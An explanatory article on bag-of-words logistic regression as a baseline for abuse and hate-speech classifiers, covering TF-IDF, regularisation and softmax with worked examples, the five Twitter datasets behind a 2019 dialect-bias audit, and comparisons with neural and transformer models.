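# Bag-of-words logistic regression as a baseline for abuse detection, and whether the bias it shows comes from the training data

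## Abuse classifiers, their training data and the claim about bias

An abuse classifier is a program that gives a social media post a label such as "hate speech", "harassment" or "neither". Social media companies use these classifiers to find posts that may break their rules. Researchers have found that the classifiers flag posts in African-American English (AAE), a dialect that many African Americans speak, more often than posts in what these studies call Standard American English (SAE).

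Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) measured this difference in an influential paper, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five public collections of labelled tweets and found differences between the dialects with all five. They deliberately used a simple method, bag-of-words logistic regression, which gives a weight to each word or short phrase in a post, adds up the weights and turns the sum into a probability. They expected a more complex model to predict abuse better but not to be less biased, because they thought the bias came from the labelled tweets. If they were right, a platform with a biased classifier should fix its data before looking for a better model.

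### How a classifier learns, and what its mistakes cost

Researchers train such a classifier on labelled posts instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect the posts and ask people, called annotators, to label each one. A training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The researchers keep some labelled posts out of training and use them to test the model on new posts. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber held back 20% of each dataset for this.

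This check can miss labelling errors because the held-out posts come from the same collection as the training posts, and the same annotators labelled both. A high score means the model agrees with those annotators about posts of that kind. If they wrongly marked a harmless dialect expression as offensive, a model scores higher when it repeats their mistake.

The model outputs a probability for each label. With two labels, the developer chooses a decision threshold, the probability above which the system flags a post. With three or more, the system usually assigns the label with the highest probability. In both cases, a false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive post that it misses. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

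False positives and false negatives can hurt the same people. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber point out that a system may penalise a victim if it mistakes a minority user's speech for abuse, and that the platform cannot act against the perpetrator if the system misses abuse against that user.

Because abuse is rare, even a classifier with a low false positive rate can make more wrong flags than correct ones. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are abusive and that the classifier flags 5% of the harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. It then wrongly flags 4,950 posts, so even if it catches all 1,000 abusive ones, about five in every six flags are mistakes. If the false positive rate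 is 10% in one dialect and 5% in another, people who never post abuse have their posts flagged twice as often in the first dialect.

Platforms are now using AI for more of this work. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported complaints from Meta employees that the company's AI systems often remove posts that should stay up and that users now find it harder to get such decisions corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators and found 10% more real violations. Both figures are averages, and an average error rate can fall even if most of the remaining errors affect one group of users, so neither figure measures how well the systems handle posts by speakers of a particular dialect.

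### African-American English, disparity and bias

AAE has its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary. It is an imperfect stand-in for race because not all African Americans use it, and some people who use it are not African American. Researchers usually have the text of a tweet but no reliable record of who wrote it, so they infer the dialect from the words. They are therefore comparing how a classifier treats two kinds of language, rather than two racial groups.

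The n-word shows why dialect makes abuse detection difficult. The form ending in "-er" is generally a racist epithet. African Americans typically use the "-a" form innocuously, and its spelling reflects the way AAE speakers drop the final r. White users also write the "-a" form, and it may then mean something else. Whether the word is abusive depends on the speaker, the listener and the setting, but a classifier that receives only the text of a single tweet has little of that information.

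Here, a *disparity* is a measured difference in how a classifier treats posts from two groups, and a *bias* is a disparity that real differences in abuse between the groups do not justify. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 AAE posts and 50 of 1,000 SAE posts, a disparity of two to one. If careful readers go through all 2,000 posts and find that the flagged posts are exactly the abusive ones, the disparity reflects a real difference in the sample, and there is no bias. If they instead find 50 abusive posts in each group, all of them flagged, the classifier is biased, because it also flagged 50 of the 950 harmless AAE posts, a false positive rate of about 5%, and none of the harmless SAE posts.

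Flag counts alone therefore cannot establish bias. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber use "bias" more loosely, to mean the differences in flag rates they measured, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out different amounts of abuse in the two groups of tweets. They wrote that a more thorough test would need trustworthy labels for both abuse and race. They expected more racist language and hate speech in the tweets associated with white users, because white users often direct racism at African Americans. They saw no reason to expect a difference in sexism.

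Reliable labels are hard to get because people disagree about what counts as abuse. Some researchers have argued that a dataset should never label the "-a" form of the n-word offensive, because it is so common among speakers of African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found this a reasonable way to avoid penalising African Americans, but thought it left open what to do when a white user directs the word at a black user. Researchers can't count false positives until questions like this are settled.

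### The five Twitter datasets

Abuse classifiers need many examples of abuse to train on, but a random sample of posts would contain few. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a study of keywords in abusive-language data, puts offensive language at under 3% of social media content. Dataset builders therefore use either biased sampling, which searches for posts containing chosen words, or boosted random sampling, which adds a smaller batch of likely abusive posts to a random sample. Four of the five datasets rely on searches, and the one by Founta and colleagues is mostly random.

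The oldest dataset comes from Waseem and Hovy's *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). They collected 136,052 tweets using seventeen search terms, including slurs, "immigrant", "islam terrorism" and the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants drew sexist comments. They labelled 16,914 of the tweets themselves, using eleven criteria based partly on critical race theory, and then asked an outside reviewer to check their work. Of these, 3,383 were sexist and 1,972 racist. Only nine users wrote all the racist tweets, most of which were anti-Muslim, so a model trained on this data learns from a narrow range of racism.

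Zeerak Waseem followed this up later in 2016 with a dataset to test whether the choice of annotators mattered. Feminist and anti-racism activists relabelled 2,876 of the earlier tweets and labelled more from the same collection. The new dataset adds a class for tweets that are both racist and sexist.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, aimed to separate hate speech from merely offensive language, arguing that systems which conflate the two treat many ordinary users as hate speakers. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, and downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, 85.4 million tweets in all. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowdworkers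 (people who do small paid tasks online) labelled each tweet, with instructions to consider the context as well as the words. By majority vote, 5% of the tweets were hate speech and 76% were offensive. Only about one in six was neither, whereas most tweets on Twitter as a whole are harmless.

Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues collected tweets for *A Large Labeled Corpus for Online Harassment Research* (2017) by searching for ten keywords and phrases related to racism, Islamophobia, homophobia, antisemitism and sexism. Two or three coders labelled each tweet, and they aimed to count only the worst content as harassment. The paper describes 35,000 tweets, but many were duplicates, and the released corpus is much smaller.

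Founta and colleagues tried to stay closer to what people actually post. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over eleven days in 2017, filtered out spam and other unsuitable tweets, and took a random sample of 70,000. They then added 10,000 tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word. In trial rounds, annotators could not reliably tell "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive" apart, so the researchers merged the three labels. Five crowdworkers then judged each tweet. The workers came from 114 countries, with 48% from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, and Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber later questioned whether all of them understood English well enough for the task.

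The table gives the sizes that the 2019 audit reported, which differ somewhat from those in the original papers. The Founta dataset has more than 80,000 tweets because its creators later released more.

| Dataset | Tweets | Classes | Sampling | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,849 | racism, sexism, neither | seventeen search terms | the two authors, plus an outside reviewer |
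| Waseem | 6,909 | racism, sexism, both, neither | same collection as Waseem and Hovy | feminist and anti-racism activists |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,783 | hate speech, offensive, neither | terms from Hatebase | three or more crowdworkers per tweet |
| Golbeck and colleagues | 20,360 | harassment, non-harassment | ten keywords and phrases | the authors, two or three coders per tweet |
| Founta and colleagues | 91,951 | abusive, hateful, spam, normal | mostly random, with a boosted batch | five crowdworkers per tweet |

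The five datasets differ in who labelled them and what the annotators were asked to look for, so a disparity that appears in all five is hard to attribute to one team's definition or one group of annotators. But all five consist of tweets, and offensive or topical terms were used at some stage to select them, so the datasets may share some faults.

### What the 2019 audit claimed

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber made their claim about the source of bias in a single sentence, while explaining their choice of model. They expected more sophisticated classifiers to improve predictive performance, but thought any bias was likely "a function of the training data itself rather than the classifier". "Expect" and "likely" are their words, and the hedging is appropriate because they trained the same type of model on every dataset, so they could not tell from their results whether a different type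 would show the same bias.

They also explained why they had avoided pretrained word embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent words, computed from large amounts of general text so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Embeddings can work well for detecting abuse, but earlier studies had found social biases in them, which the authors did not want to bring into their own models. The claim fits best where a model learns from the labelled tweets alone, because a model that uses embeddings also contains information from text that no annotator in the five projects labelled, and its bias could come from somewhere other than the labelled tweets.

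In their limitations section, the authors wrote that results might vary with other classifiers or features, and that more sophisticated modelling might reduce bias or make it worse. They still advised, in line with their original expectation, that efforts to measure and reduce bias should start with how researchers collect and label data.

The word "classifier" in the claim needs some care. A trained classifier is itself a product of its data, so setting one against the other makes sense only if "classifier" means the method of training. Write *A* for a training method, including the type of model, and *D* for a labelled dataset. Let *R*(*A*, *D*) be the share of AAE posts that the resulting classifier flags, divided by the share of SAE posts that it flags. A value of 1 means no disparity. The audit measured *R* for one method on five datasets, and its claim is about what happens with other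 methods. It can be read in three ways:

- (a) Any reasonable model trained on these data will show a disparity: *R* stays above 1 whatever the method.
- (b) The size of the disparity found with a simple model is the size that other models would show: *R* stays about the same whatever the method.
- (c) Changing the data would remove the disparity and changing the model would not: some corrected version of *D* brings *R* close to 1, and no reasonable choice of *A* does so on the original data.

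The word "reasonable" is needed to exclude useless models, such as one that labels every post harmless and therefore shows no disparity. A fair counterexample to (a) must detect abuse about as well as the simple model while treating the two dialects alike. If (a) holds, a company that trains on one of these datasets should expect a disparity and test for it, however advanced its model.

Reading (b) is the stronger claim. If the simple model gives a ratio of 2 and a newer one gives 1.4, then (a) still holds but (b) is false. The difference matters for auditing. Logistic regression takes little compute to train, and under (b) an outside researcher could use it to estimate the disparity of a system they cannot inspect, provided they had its training data. If (b) is false, that estimate may be much too high or too low, and someone has to measure each deployed system directly.

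A platform that accepts reading (c) would spend money on new samples and better-informed annotators, and would expect little from a new model or a training method designed to reduce bias. Testing (c) takes experiments that change only the model and experiments that change only the data. The second kind is essential because (a) could be true and (c) false. A disparity that persisted with every model might also persist after every feasible correction of the labels.

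## How a bag-of-words logistic regression scores a post

The classifier that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained on each dataset first turns a post into a list of numbers that record which words and short phrases the post contains, and then adds up weights. Researchers choose the settings for both steps, and training finds the weights. In the notation above, the settings are part of the method *A*, while the weights depend on both *A* and the dataset *D*.

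### From a post to a list of features

In the audit, the researchers first removed extra white space and replaced every link and every mention of another user with a placeholder, so the model can detect that a post mentions someone, but not whom.

They then split each tweet into tokens, mostly words, which the model counts. By default, the Python library scikit-learn keeps only words of at least two letters and splits "we've" into "we" and "ve", according to its *Feature extraction* guide. The two-letter minimum would discard "u", a common way of writing "you" on Twitter.

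The next step is stemming, which cuts off word endings so that "insult", "insults" and "insulted" become one token. This pools the evidence from related words, but it can also merge words that should stay separate. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, whose 2017 classifier was a forerunner of the audit's, checked for this and found that key terms stayed distinct, including a homophobic slur and its shortened form.

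The audit used n-grams of up to three words, built from the stemmed tokens. "Not a nice person" gives nine features: four single words, three pairs ("not a", "a nice", "nice person") and two triples ("not a nice", "a nice person"). The pairs and triples preserve some word order. In an example from scikit-learn's guide, "This is the first document" and "Is this the first document?" have the same single-word counts. Adding pairs distinguishes them, because only the question contains "is this".

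The authors kept at most 10,000 features per dataset. A cap like this usually keeps the n-grams that occur most often in the training posts, but Lee, Yoon and Jung (2018), in *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter*, kept the 14,000 word features with the highest TF-IDF values, a measure explained below. Either way, the model ignores anything outside its vocabulary, so an expression that is missing from the training posts or too rare to be kept has no effect on a new post's score.

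Some systems use short sequences of characters instead of words as features, which helps with misspellings. In a word model, "words" and the typing error "wprds" are two unrelated features. If the features are pairs of characters, counting the space at either end, the two strings share four of their eight distinct pairs, so what the model learns from "words" partly carries over to "wprds". The same applies to deliberate disguises such as "id1ot".

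This overlap can also be a drawback. A word model treats the "-er" and "-a" spellings of the n-word as separate features and can give them very different weights. The two spellings share most of their letters, so in a character model part of the weight learned from the racist epithet also counts against the "-a" form, unless features that include the ending cancel it out.

Researchers have had mixed results with character features. Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, found that character features beat earlier methods at detecting abuse in online comments. Lee and colleagues used logistic regression on the Founta dataset to compare runs of three to eight characters with runs of one to three words, and found almost no difference in F1 score (0.783 against 0.780), which is explained below.

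### Weighting the features by TF-IDF

Raw counts would give a word like "the" as much influence as a rarer and more informative one. TF-IDF corrects for this by multiplying two quantities. The term frequency, tf, is the number of times a term occurs in the post. The inverse document frequency, idf, is larger for terms that occur in fewer posts. In a collection of *n* posts, of which df(*t*) contain the term *t*, one common version is

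idf(*t*) = ln(*n* / df(*t*)) + 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. A term that occurs in every post has an idf of 1, because ln(1) is 0, and a term found in one post out of a hundred has an idf of about 5.6. scikit-learn by default uses a smoothed version,

idf(*t*) = ln((1 + *n*) / (1 + df(*t*))) + 1

which gives the values one would get from an extra post containing every term once. This prevents division by zero.

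Another variant, called sublinear scaling, replaces tf with 1 + ln(tf), so a word repeated ten times counts about 3.3 times as much as a word that occurs once, rather than ten times. Bestgen (2022), in *A simple language-agnostic yet very strong baseline system for hate speech*, tried this variant with character n-grams. Sublinear scaling makes little difference to word features in tweets, where most words occur only once. According to scikit-learn's guide, TF-IDF values can be noisy for very short texts, and recording only whether a word is present may be more stable.

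The last step is length normalisation, which stops long posts from getting larger values just because they contain more words. The usual method, L2 normalisation, divides each value by the square root of the sum of the squared values, so that the squares add up to 1. L1 normalisation divides by the sum of the values instead.

Gaydhani, Doma and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Hate Speech and Offensive Language on Twitter using Machine Learning*, found that the choice between L1 and L2 normalisation can determine whether longer n-grams help. When they added word pairs and triples to single words, the accuracy of their logistic regression rose from about 88% to about 92% with L2, but fell from about 82% to 79% with L1. The reason may be that L1 makes the inputs much smaller. A ten-word tweet has 27 n-grams of up to three words. If all had equal TF-IDF values, each would be about 0.19 after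 L2 normalisation but only 0.04 after L1. The model needs very large weights to make a confident prediction from such small inputs, and training penalises large weights.

### From features to a probability

Write *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on for the feature values of a post, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the weights. The model first computes a score,

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

where *b*, the intercept, is the score of a post with no known features. A positive weight counts towards abuse and a negative weight against it. The score can be any number, so the model passes it through the logistic function, which turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

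*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

To see the whole calculation, take a collection of five invented posts:

1. love you, you idiot
2. you idiot
3. you are late
4. love you
5. love that you called

The table shows how the model scores the first post, using smoothed idf and L2 normalisation. For simplicity, the example uses only single words. The weights are invented, and the intercept is −1.

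| Word | Count in post 1 | Posts with the word | idf | Count × idf | Normalised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 1 | 3 | 1.405 | 1.405 | 0.473 | −1.5 | −0.709 |
| you | 2 | 5 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.673 | 0.5 | 0.336 |
| idiot | 1 | 2 | 1.693 | 1.693 | 0.569 | 4.0 | 2.278 |

The normalised values come from dividing by √(1.405² + 2² + 1.693²), which is 2.974. Adding the contributions to the intercept gives *z* = −1 − 0.709 + 0.336 + 2.278 = 0.905, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.71. The system therefore flags the post at a decision threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Most readers would probably take the post as affectionate, which would make the flag a false positive.

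The weights can be interpreted directly in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.71 means odds of about 2.5 to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the score *z* is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. A feature with value *x* and weight *w* therefore adds *wx* to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^(*wx*). In the example, "idiot" adds 2.278, which multiplies the odds of abuse by almost ten. Without that contribution, the probability would fall from 0.71 to 0.20.

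Length normalisation and overlapping n-grams complicate this reading. Because of length normalisation, a word's effect depends on how much else is in the post. In the two-word post "you idiot", the value of "idiot" rises from 0.569 to 0.861, its contribution rises to 3.44, and the probability is 0.94. N-grams overlap, so if "you idiot" is also a feature in the audit's model, the insult's effect is spread over several weights, and someone who looked only at the weight of "idiot" might underestimate it.

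### Fitting the weights and choosing the penalty

Training looks for the weights that make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Let *y* be 1 for a training post that annotators labelled abusive and 0 for one they labelled harmless. With an L2 penalty, the loss is

−Σ [*y* ln(*p*) + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + α Σ *w*²

The first sum runs over the training posts and measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the labels. If annotators had labelled "love you, you idiot" abusive, the probability of 0.71 would add 0.34 to the loss. If they had labelled it harmless, the same probability would add 1.24, and training would tend to lower the weights of "idiot" and "you".

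The second sum is the regularisation penalty, whose strength is set by α. It runs over the weights but usually not the intercept. Without a penalty, a feature that occurred only in abusive posts would get an ever larger weight, even if it occurred once and by accident. This danger is greatest in small datasets. The Waseem dataset left only about 5,500 tweets for training, so with up to 10,000 features the model could have more weights than examples.

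An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, α Σ |*w*|, and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Under L2, the penalty added by a small increase in a weight shrinks towards zero as the weight does, so even a slightly useful feature keeps a small weight. Under L1, the added penalty stays at α per unit, so a feature that does not improve the fit by at least that much gets a weight of zero. In 2017, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues used L1 to reduce the number of features, then L2 for the final model. In the 2019 audit, the logistic regression is described only as "regularized".

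The L2-penalised loss has a single minimum, so training that runs to completion reaches the same weights from any starting point. A neural network's final weights can depend on where training starts. Once a researcher has fixed the settings, the training tweets and their labels fully determine the logistic regression, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets.

The audit used stratified five-fold cross-validation on each dataset's training tweets to choose the strength of the penalty. This method splits the tweets into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. "Stratified" means that every part has the same mix of classes, which matters when a class is rare. Only about 1,000 of the training tweets in the 2017 Davidson dataset are hate speech, and stratification puts about 200 of them in each part.

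They repeated the procedure for a range of penalty strengths and kept the one with the best average F1 score. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, with *recall*, the share of abusive posts that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier imagined earlier, which caught all 1,000 abusive posts but also flagged 4,950 harmless ones, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.17 and an F1 of 0.29. The authors chose the penalty that made each model's predictions best match the annotators' labels, without considering the dialect of the tweets. They then retrained each model on all the training tweets and tested it on the held-out 20%.

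Many programs set the strength of the penalty with a parameter called *C*, where a larger *C* means a weaker penalty. Gaydhani and colleagues got their best results with *C* = 100, a very weak penalty. Bestgen chose values between 0.083 and 6, depending on the language and task, and also adjusted the weight of each class so that errors on some classes counted more than errors on others.

### More than two classes

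Four of the five datasets have three or four classes, so a single weight per feature is not enough. One solution is to train a separate model for each class against all the others and choose the class with the highest probability, as Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues did. "Idiot" might then have a large positive weight in the "offensive" model, a small one in the "hate speech" model and a negative one in the "neither" model.

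The alternative is to train one model that computes a score *z* for every class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For class *k*, the formula is

*p*ₖ = e^(*z*ₖ) / (e^(*z*₁) + e^(*z*₂) + … + e^(*z*ₘ))

where *m* is the number of classes. This is called the softmax function, and with two classes it reduces to the logistic function. Scores of 0.4 for hate speech, 1.2 for offensive and −0.5 for neither, for example, give probabilities of 0.28, 0.61 and 0.11.

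The system chooses the most probable class, even if its probability is below 0.5. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3 for hate speech, 0.3 for offensive and 0.4 for neither. The system chooses "neither", although the estimated probability that the post belongs to one of the other two classes is 0.6. A platform that wanted to catch both kinds could add their probabilities and set a threshold on the sum.

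### What the model cannot represent

N-grams of up to three words capture only local order. "Not a nice person" contains the triple "not a nice", which can have its own weight. But no run of three words in "not a very nice person" includes both "not" and "nice", so the model has no feature that links them. Gaydhani and colleagues noticed that their model did not account for negation. This may be partly because they removed very common words before forming n-grams, and standard lists of such words often include "not".

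A related limit is that each feature has one fixed weight. "You are stupid" and "you are not clever" are insults, while "you are not stupid" and "you are clever" are not. With single words as features, and leaving length normalisation aside, no set of weights classifies all four correctly. The weight of "not" would have to be negative to score "you are not stupid" lower than "you are stupid", and positive to score "you are not clever" higher than "you are clever". Adding the word pairs "not stupid" and "not clever" solves the problem here, but only if they are frequent enough in the training posts to become features.

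Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues found errors of this kind in their 2017 classifier. It misclassified a post that praised an openly queer actor's leading role, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer". It also missed a post that contained no slur but called people who were not Anglo-Saxon Protestants "foreign filth". A model that handles combinations of words better might classify both posts correctly without any new information.

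Other errors come from information that is missing from the post. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group have adopted among themselves, often as a sign of friendship or solidarity. Suppose a Black user greets a friend with a short message that contains the "-a" form of the n-word, and a white user sends the same words to a Black stranger. Once placeholders have replaced the names, the two posts have identical features, so the model gives them the same probability whatever its weights, and any threshold flags both or neither. More examples can't solve this, and neither can a more complex model that receives only the same text.

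Larger models also have trouble with reclaimed slurs. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which tested language models as hate speech classifiers, a model called GLM wrongly flagged 13 non-hateful statements about Black people, eight of which contained reclaimed slurs. People struggle too, as Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* when they asked six annotators from the Black community about 100 texts containing the n-word, including whether they would report each one as hate speech. Agreement was barely above chance, at 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the text alone is often not enough to tell whether something is hate speech, even for readers who know the usage well.

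The conversation around a post can supply some of the missing information. Lee and colleagues describe a tweet labelled abusive in which someone complains about boarding a bus and finding an "as\*\*ole" on it. The tweet replied to someone who hated it when passengers with wheelchairs got on, so the insult reads as a rebuke. Yet when the researchers also gave their neural networks the earlier tweets, the overall scores hardly changed.

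Information about the writer might help more, but platforms often don't have it, and it is hard to guess. Tedeschini and Fasulo (*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, 2026) trained a model to estimate whether the writer of an Italian or Spanish post belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, then used what it had learned in a second model to detect reclaimed slurs. The combined system did about as well as a strong language model without that information.

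## How well the simple model performs as a baseline

On many abuse datasets, bag-of-words logistic regression scores only a few points below much larger models. On others the gap is far wider, especially where hate speech is rare. Models of every kind do worse on posts unlike the ones they trained on.

### Why researchers run a simple model first

A baseline helps researchers judge whether a complex model improves results enough to justify its complexity. For example, a neural network with an F1 score of 0.85 adds little if logistic regression scores 0.84 on the same data, but if logistic regression scores only 0.60, the network has learned something that the simple model missed.

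Linear models can require far less computation than transformers, neural networks that interpret each word using the words around it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Classifier*, compared linear models with BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of general text, on six collections of legal texts. The linear models were support vector machines, which add up weighted features as logistic regression does but fit the weights with a different loss. The basic version took between two seconds and four minutes to train on an ordinary processor. BERT took between three and 44 hours on four graphics processors, including the search for good settings.

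The baseline also revealed a mistake that someone who had run only BERT might have missed. On one collection of human rights cases, BERT scored 61.9 out of 100 and the linear model 64.0, although an earlier team had reached 71.2 with BERT. Lin and colleagues traced the problem to document length. BERT processes only the first 512 tokens by default, but the earlier team had split each case into segments.

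Complex models can fail on tweets too. When Lee and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a text in order, on the individual characters of the Founta tweets, it labelled practically every tweet "normal". It scored 0.457, against 0.783 for logistic regression. (These are weighted F1 scores, in which each class counts in proportion to its size.)

Logistic regression also has few settings, and researchers can easily reproduce its results and look up which words count towards abuse.

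### The first results on abuse data

Waseem and Hovy's 2016 paper helped make logistic regression a standard method for detecting hate speech on Twitter. Their model reached an F1 of about 0.74 with character n-grams and about 0.65 with word n-grams.

In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) studied personal attacks on Wikipedia. They had ten crowdworkers label each of about 116,000 comments, and compared logistic regression with a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Character n-grams again worked better than words.

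In the same year, the classifier by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues reached an overall F1 of 0.90. But most tweets in the dataset were offensive but not hateful, and the model did much worse on the hateful ones. Its precision for hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, so more than half of its hate speech labels were wrong and it missed about four in ten hateful tweets.

These three results are hard to compare because each team used its own data and labels.

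### The 2018 replication

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt and compared models from four earlier papers, retraining four types of two-class model on each of four datasets. Logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron took character n-grams as input, while an LSTM (a recurrent network) and a "CNN+GRU" took sequences of words. The CNN+GRU first detects short patterns of words and then passes them to a recurrent network.

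The first dataset was the Wikipedia comments, and the second was the Waseem and Hovy tweets, with racism and sexism merged into one class. The third was the 2017 Davidson tweets, with the offensive and harmless ones merged so that the models had to separate hate speech from everything else. The fourth contained 2,435 tweets, some of them hateful towards refugees and Muslims.

The table gives macro F1 scores. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

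| Dataset | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron | CNN+GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Davidson: hate or not | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Refugees and Muslims | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Logistic regression came within 0.01 of the best score on three of the four datasets. On the smallest dataset, it beat both recurrent models. It clearly lost only on the Davidson tweets, where it scored 0.07 below the best model. Only about 6% of those tweets are hate speech, and most of the rest are offensive tweets that may use similar words. The 0.07 gap was still much smaller than the differences between datasets.

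Gröndahl and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had learned features similar to simple n-grams. That is plausible, but similar scores do not prove it. They also ran preliminary tests of an early pretrained language model, which scored below the older models on all three Twitter datasets. Transformers did better in later comparisons.

The researchers then tested the models on datasets the models had not been trained on, and the scores fell sharply. Logistic regression trained on Wikipedia comments dropped from 0.86 to between 0.24 and 0.50 on the tweets, and the multilayer perceptron's results were almost the same. The CNN+GRU trained on the Davidson tweets scored 0.11 on Wikipedia. A model that labeled every comment an attack would score about 0.10, so the CNN+GRU probably flagged nearly all of them.

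These results are weak evidence on whether simple or complex models transfer better, because no recurrent network was trained on the same dataset as logistic regression. Both recurrent models, the LSTM and the CNN+GRU, were trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. The LSTM scored lower than the CNN+GRU on those tweets but 0.03 to 0.09 higher on the other three datasets.

In another test, the team gave the models tweets that annotators had labelled offensive but not hateful. Logistic regression trained on Wikipedia misclassified 60% of them as hateful, and the CNN+GRU trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets misclassified 77%. The same type of model trained on the refugee dataset misclassified only 11%, but that figure is misleading because its vocabulary lacked over 40% of the words in an average tweet, and it had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of harmless speech.

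Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that the type of model matters less than the data and the labelling criteria. This resembles the expectation about bias in the 2019 audit, but it concerns accuracy, and equally accurate models can treat two dialects differently. Suppose two models catch the same abusive posts, and each wrongly flags 100 posts from a set of 1,000 harmless AAE posts and 1,000 harmless SAE posts. The first flags 50 in each dialect, while the second flags 80 in AAE and 20 in SAE. They have the same F1, but the second model's false positive rate is four times as high for AAE as for SAE.

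Models with similar scores can make different mistakes. In *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models*, Gao and Huang (2017) trained logistic regression and an LSTM on 1,528 comments from the Fox News website. Using only the text of the comments, logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.517 and the LSTM had 0.499. Versions that also used the article's title and the user's screen name each found about half of the hateful comments. When the researchers took the higher of the two models' scores for each comment, they found 68%, so each model was catching comments that the other missed. Finding out whether such differences affect one dialect more than another requires experiments that measure disparity.

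### The gap to fine-tuned transformers

Since 2018, researchers have mostly moved to transformers fine-tuned on labelled posts. Bestgen's results in a 2021 competition, using character n-grams, were an early sign of where logistic regression would fall behind. On a four-class problem in Hindi, Bestgen came second of 24 teams with a macro F1 of 0.559, against 0.560 for the winner. On the two-class problem in English, logistic regression scored 0.764 and the winner 0.831. Replacing logistic regression with a combination of many small decision trees raised the English score to 0.782, which ranked 23rd of 56. Bestgen had expected the approach to be more competitive in Hindi and Marathi, because English has far more pretrained models and other resources.

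Three studies from 2025 and 2026 compare bag-of-words models with fine-tuned transformers on abuse data. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) tested 38 model configurations, including RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and logistic regression with TF-IDF. Its combined dataset contains the Davidson tweets, the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and insults that the company Impermium collected from several platforms.

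In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation*, Nge, Su and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained models with Delta TF-IDF, a variant of TF-IDF that gives more weight to words that distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones. Their data include posts from the social networks Gab and Reddit, sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, and tweets by extremist groups, which contain much implicit hate.

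In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) built a Polish classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They compared a Polish relative of BERT with logistic regression on word and character n-grams.

The table sets the bag-of-words model against the best fine-tuned model in each study.

| Study | Test data | Measure | Bag of words | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
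| Abusaqer and colleagues | three datasets combined | F1 | 0.890 | 0.926 |
| Abusaqer and colleagues | Impermium insults | F1 | 0.567 | 0.803 |
| Abusaqer and colleagues | 267,388 posts, half hateful | accuracy | 0.839 | 0.919 |
| Nge and colleagues | Gab and Reddit | macro F1 | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| Nge and colleagues | Stormfront | macro F1 | 0.558 | 0.815 |
| Nge and colleagues | tweets by extremist groups | macro F1 | 0.412 | 0.490 |
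| Górski and colleagues | Polish, same sources as training | macro F1 | 0.868 | 0.911 |
| Górski and colleagues | Polish, unfamiliar harmful requests | macro F1 | 0.462 | 0.496 |

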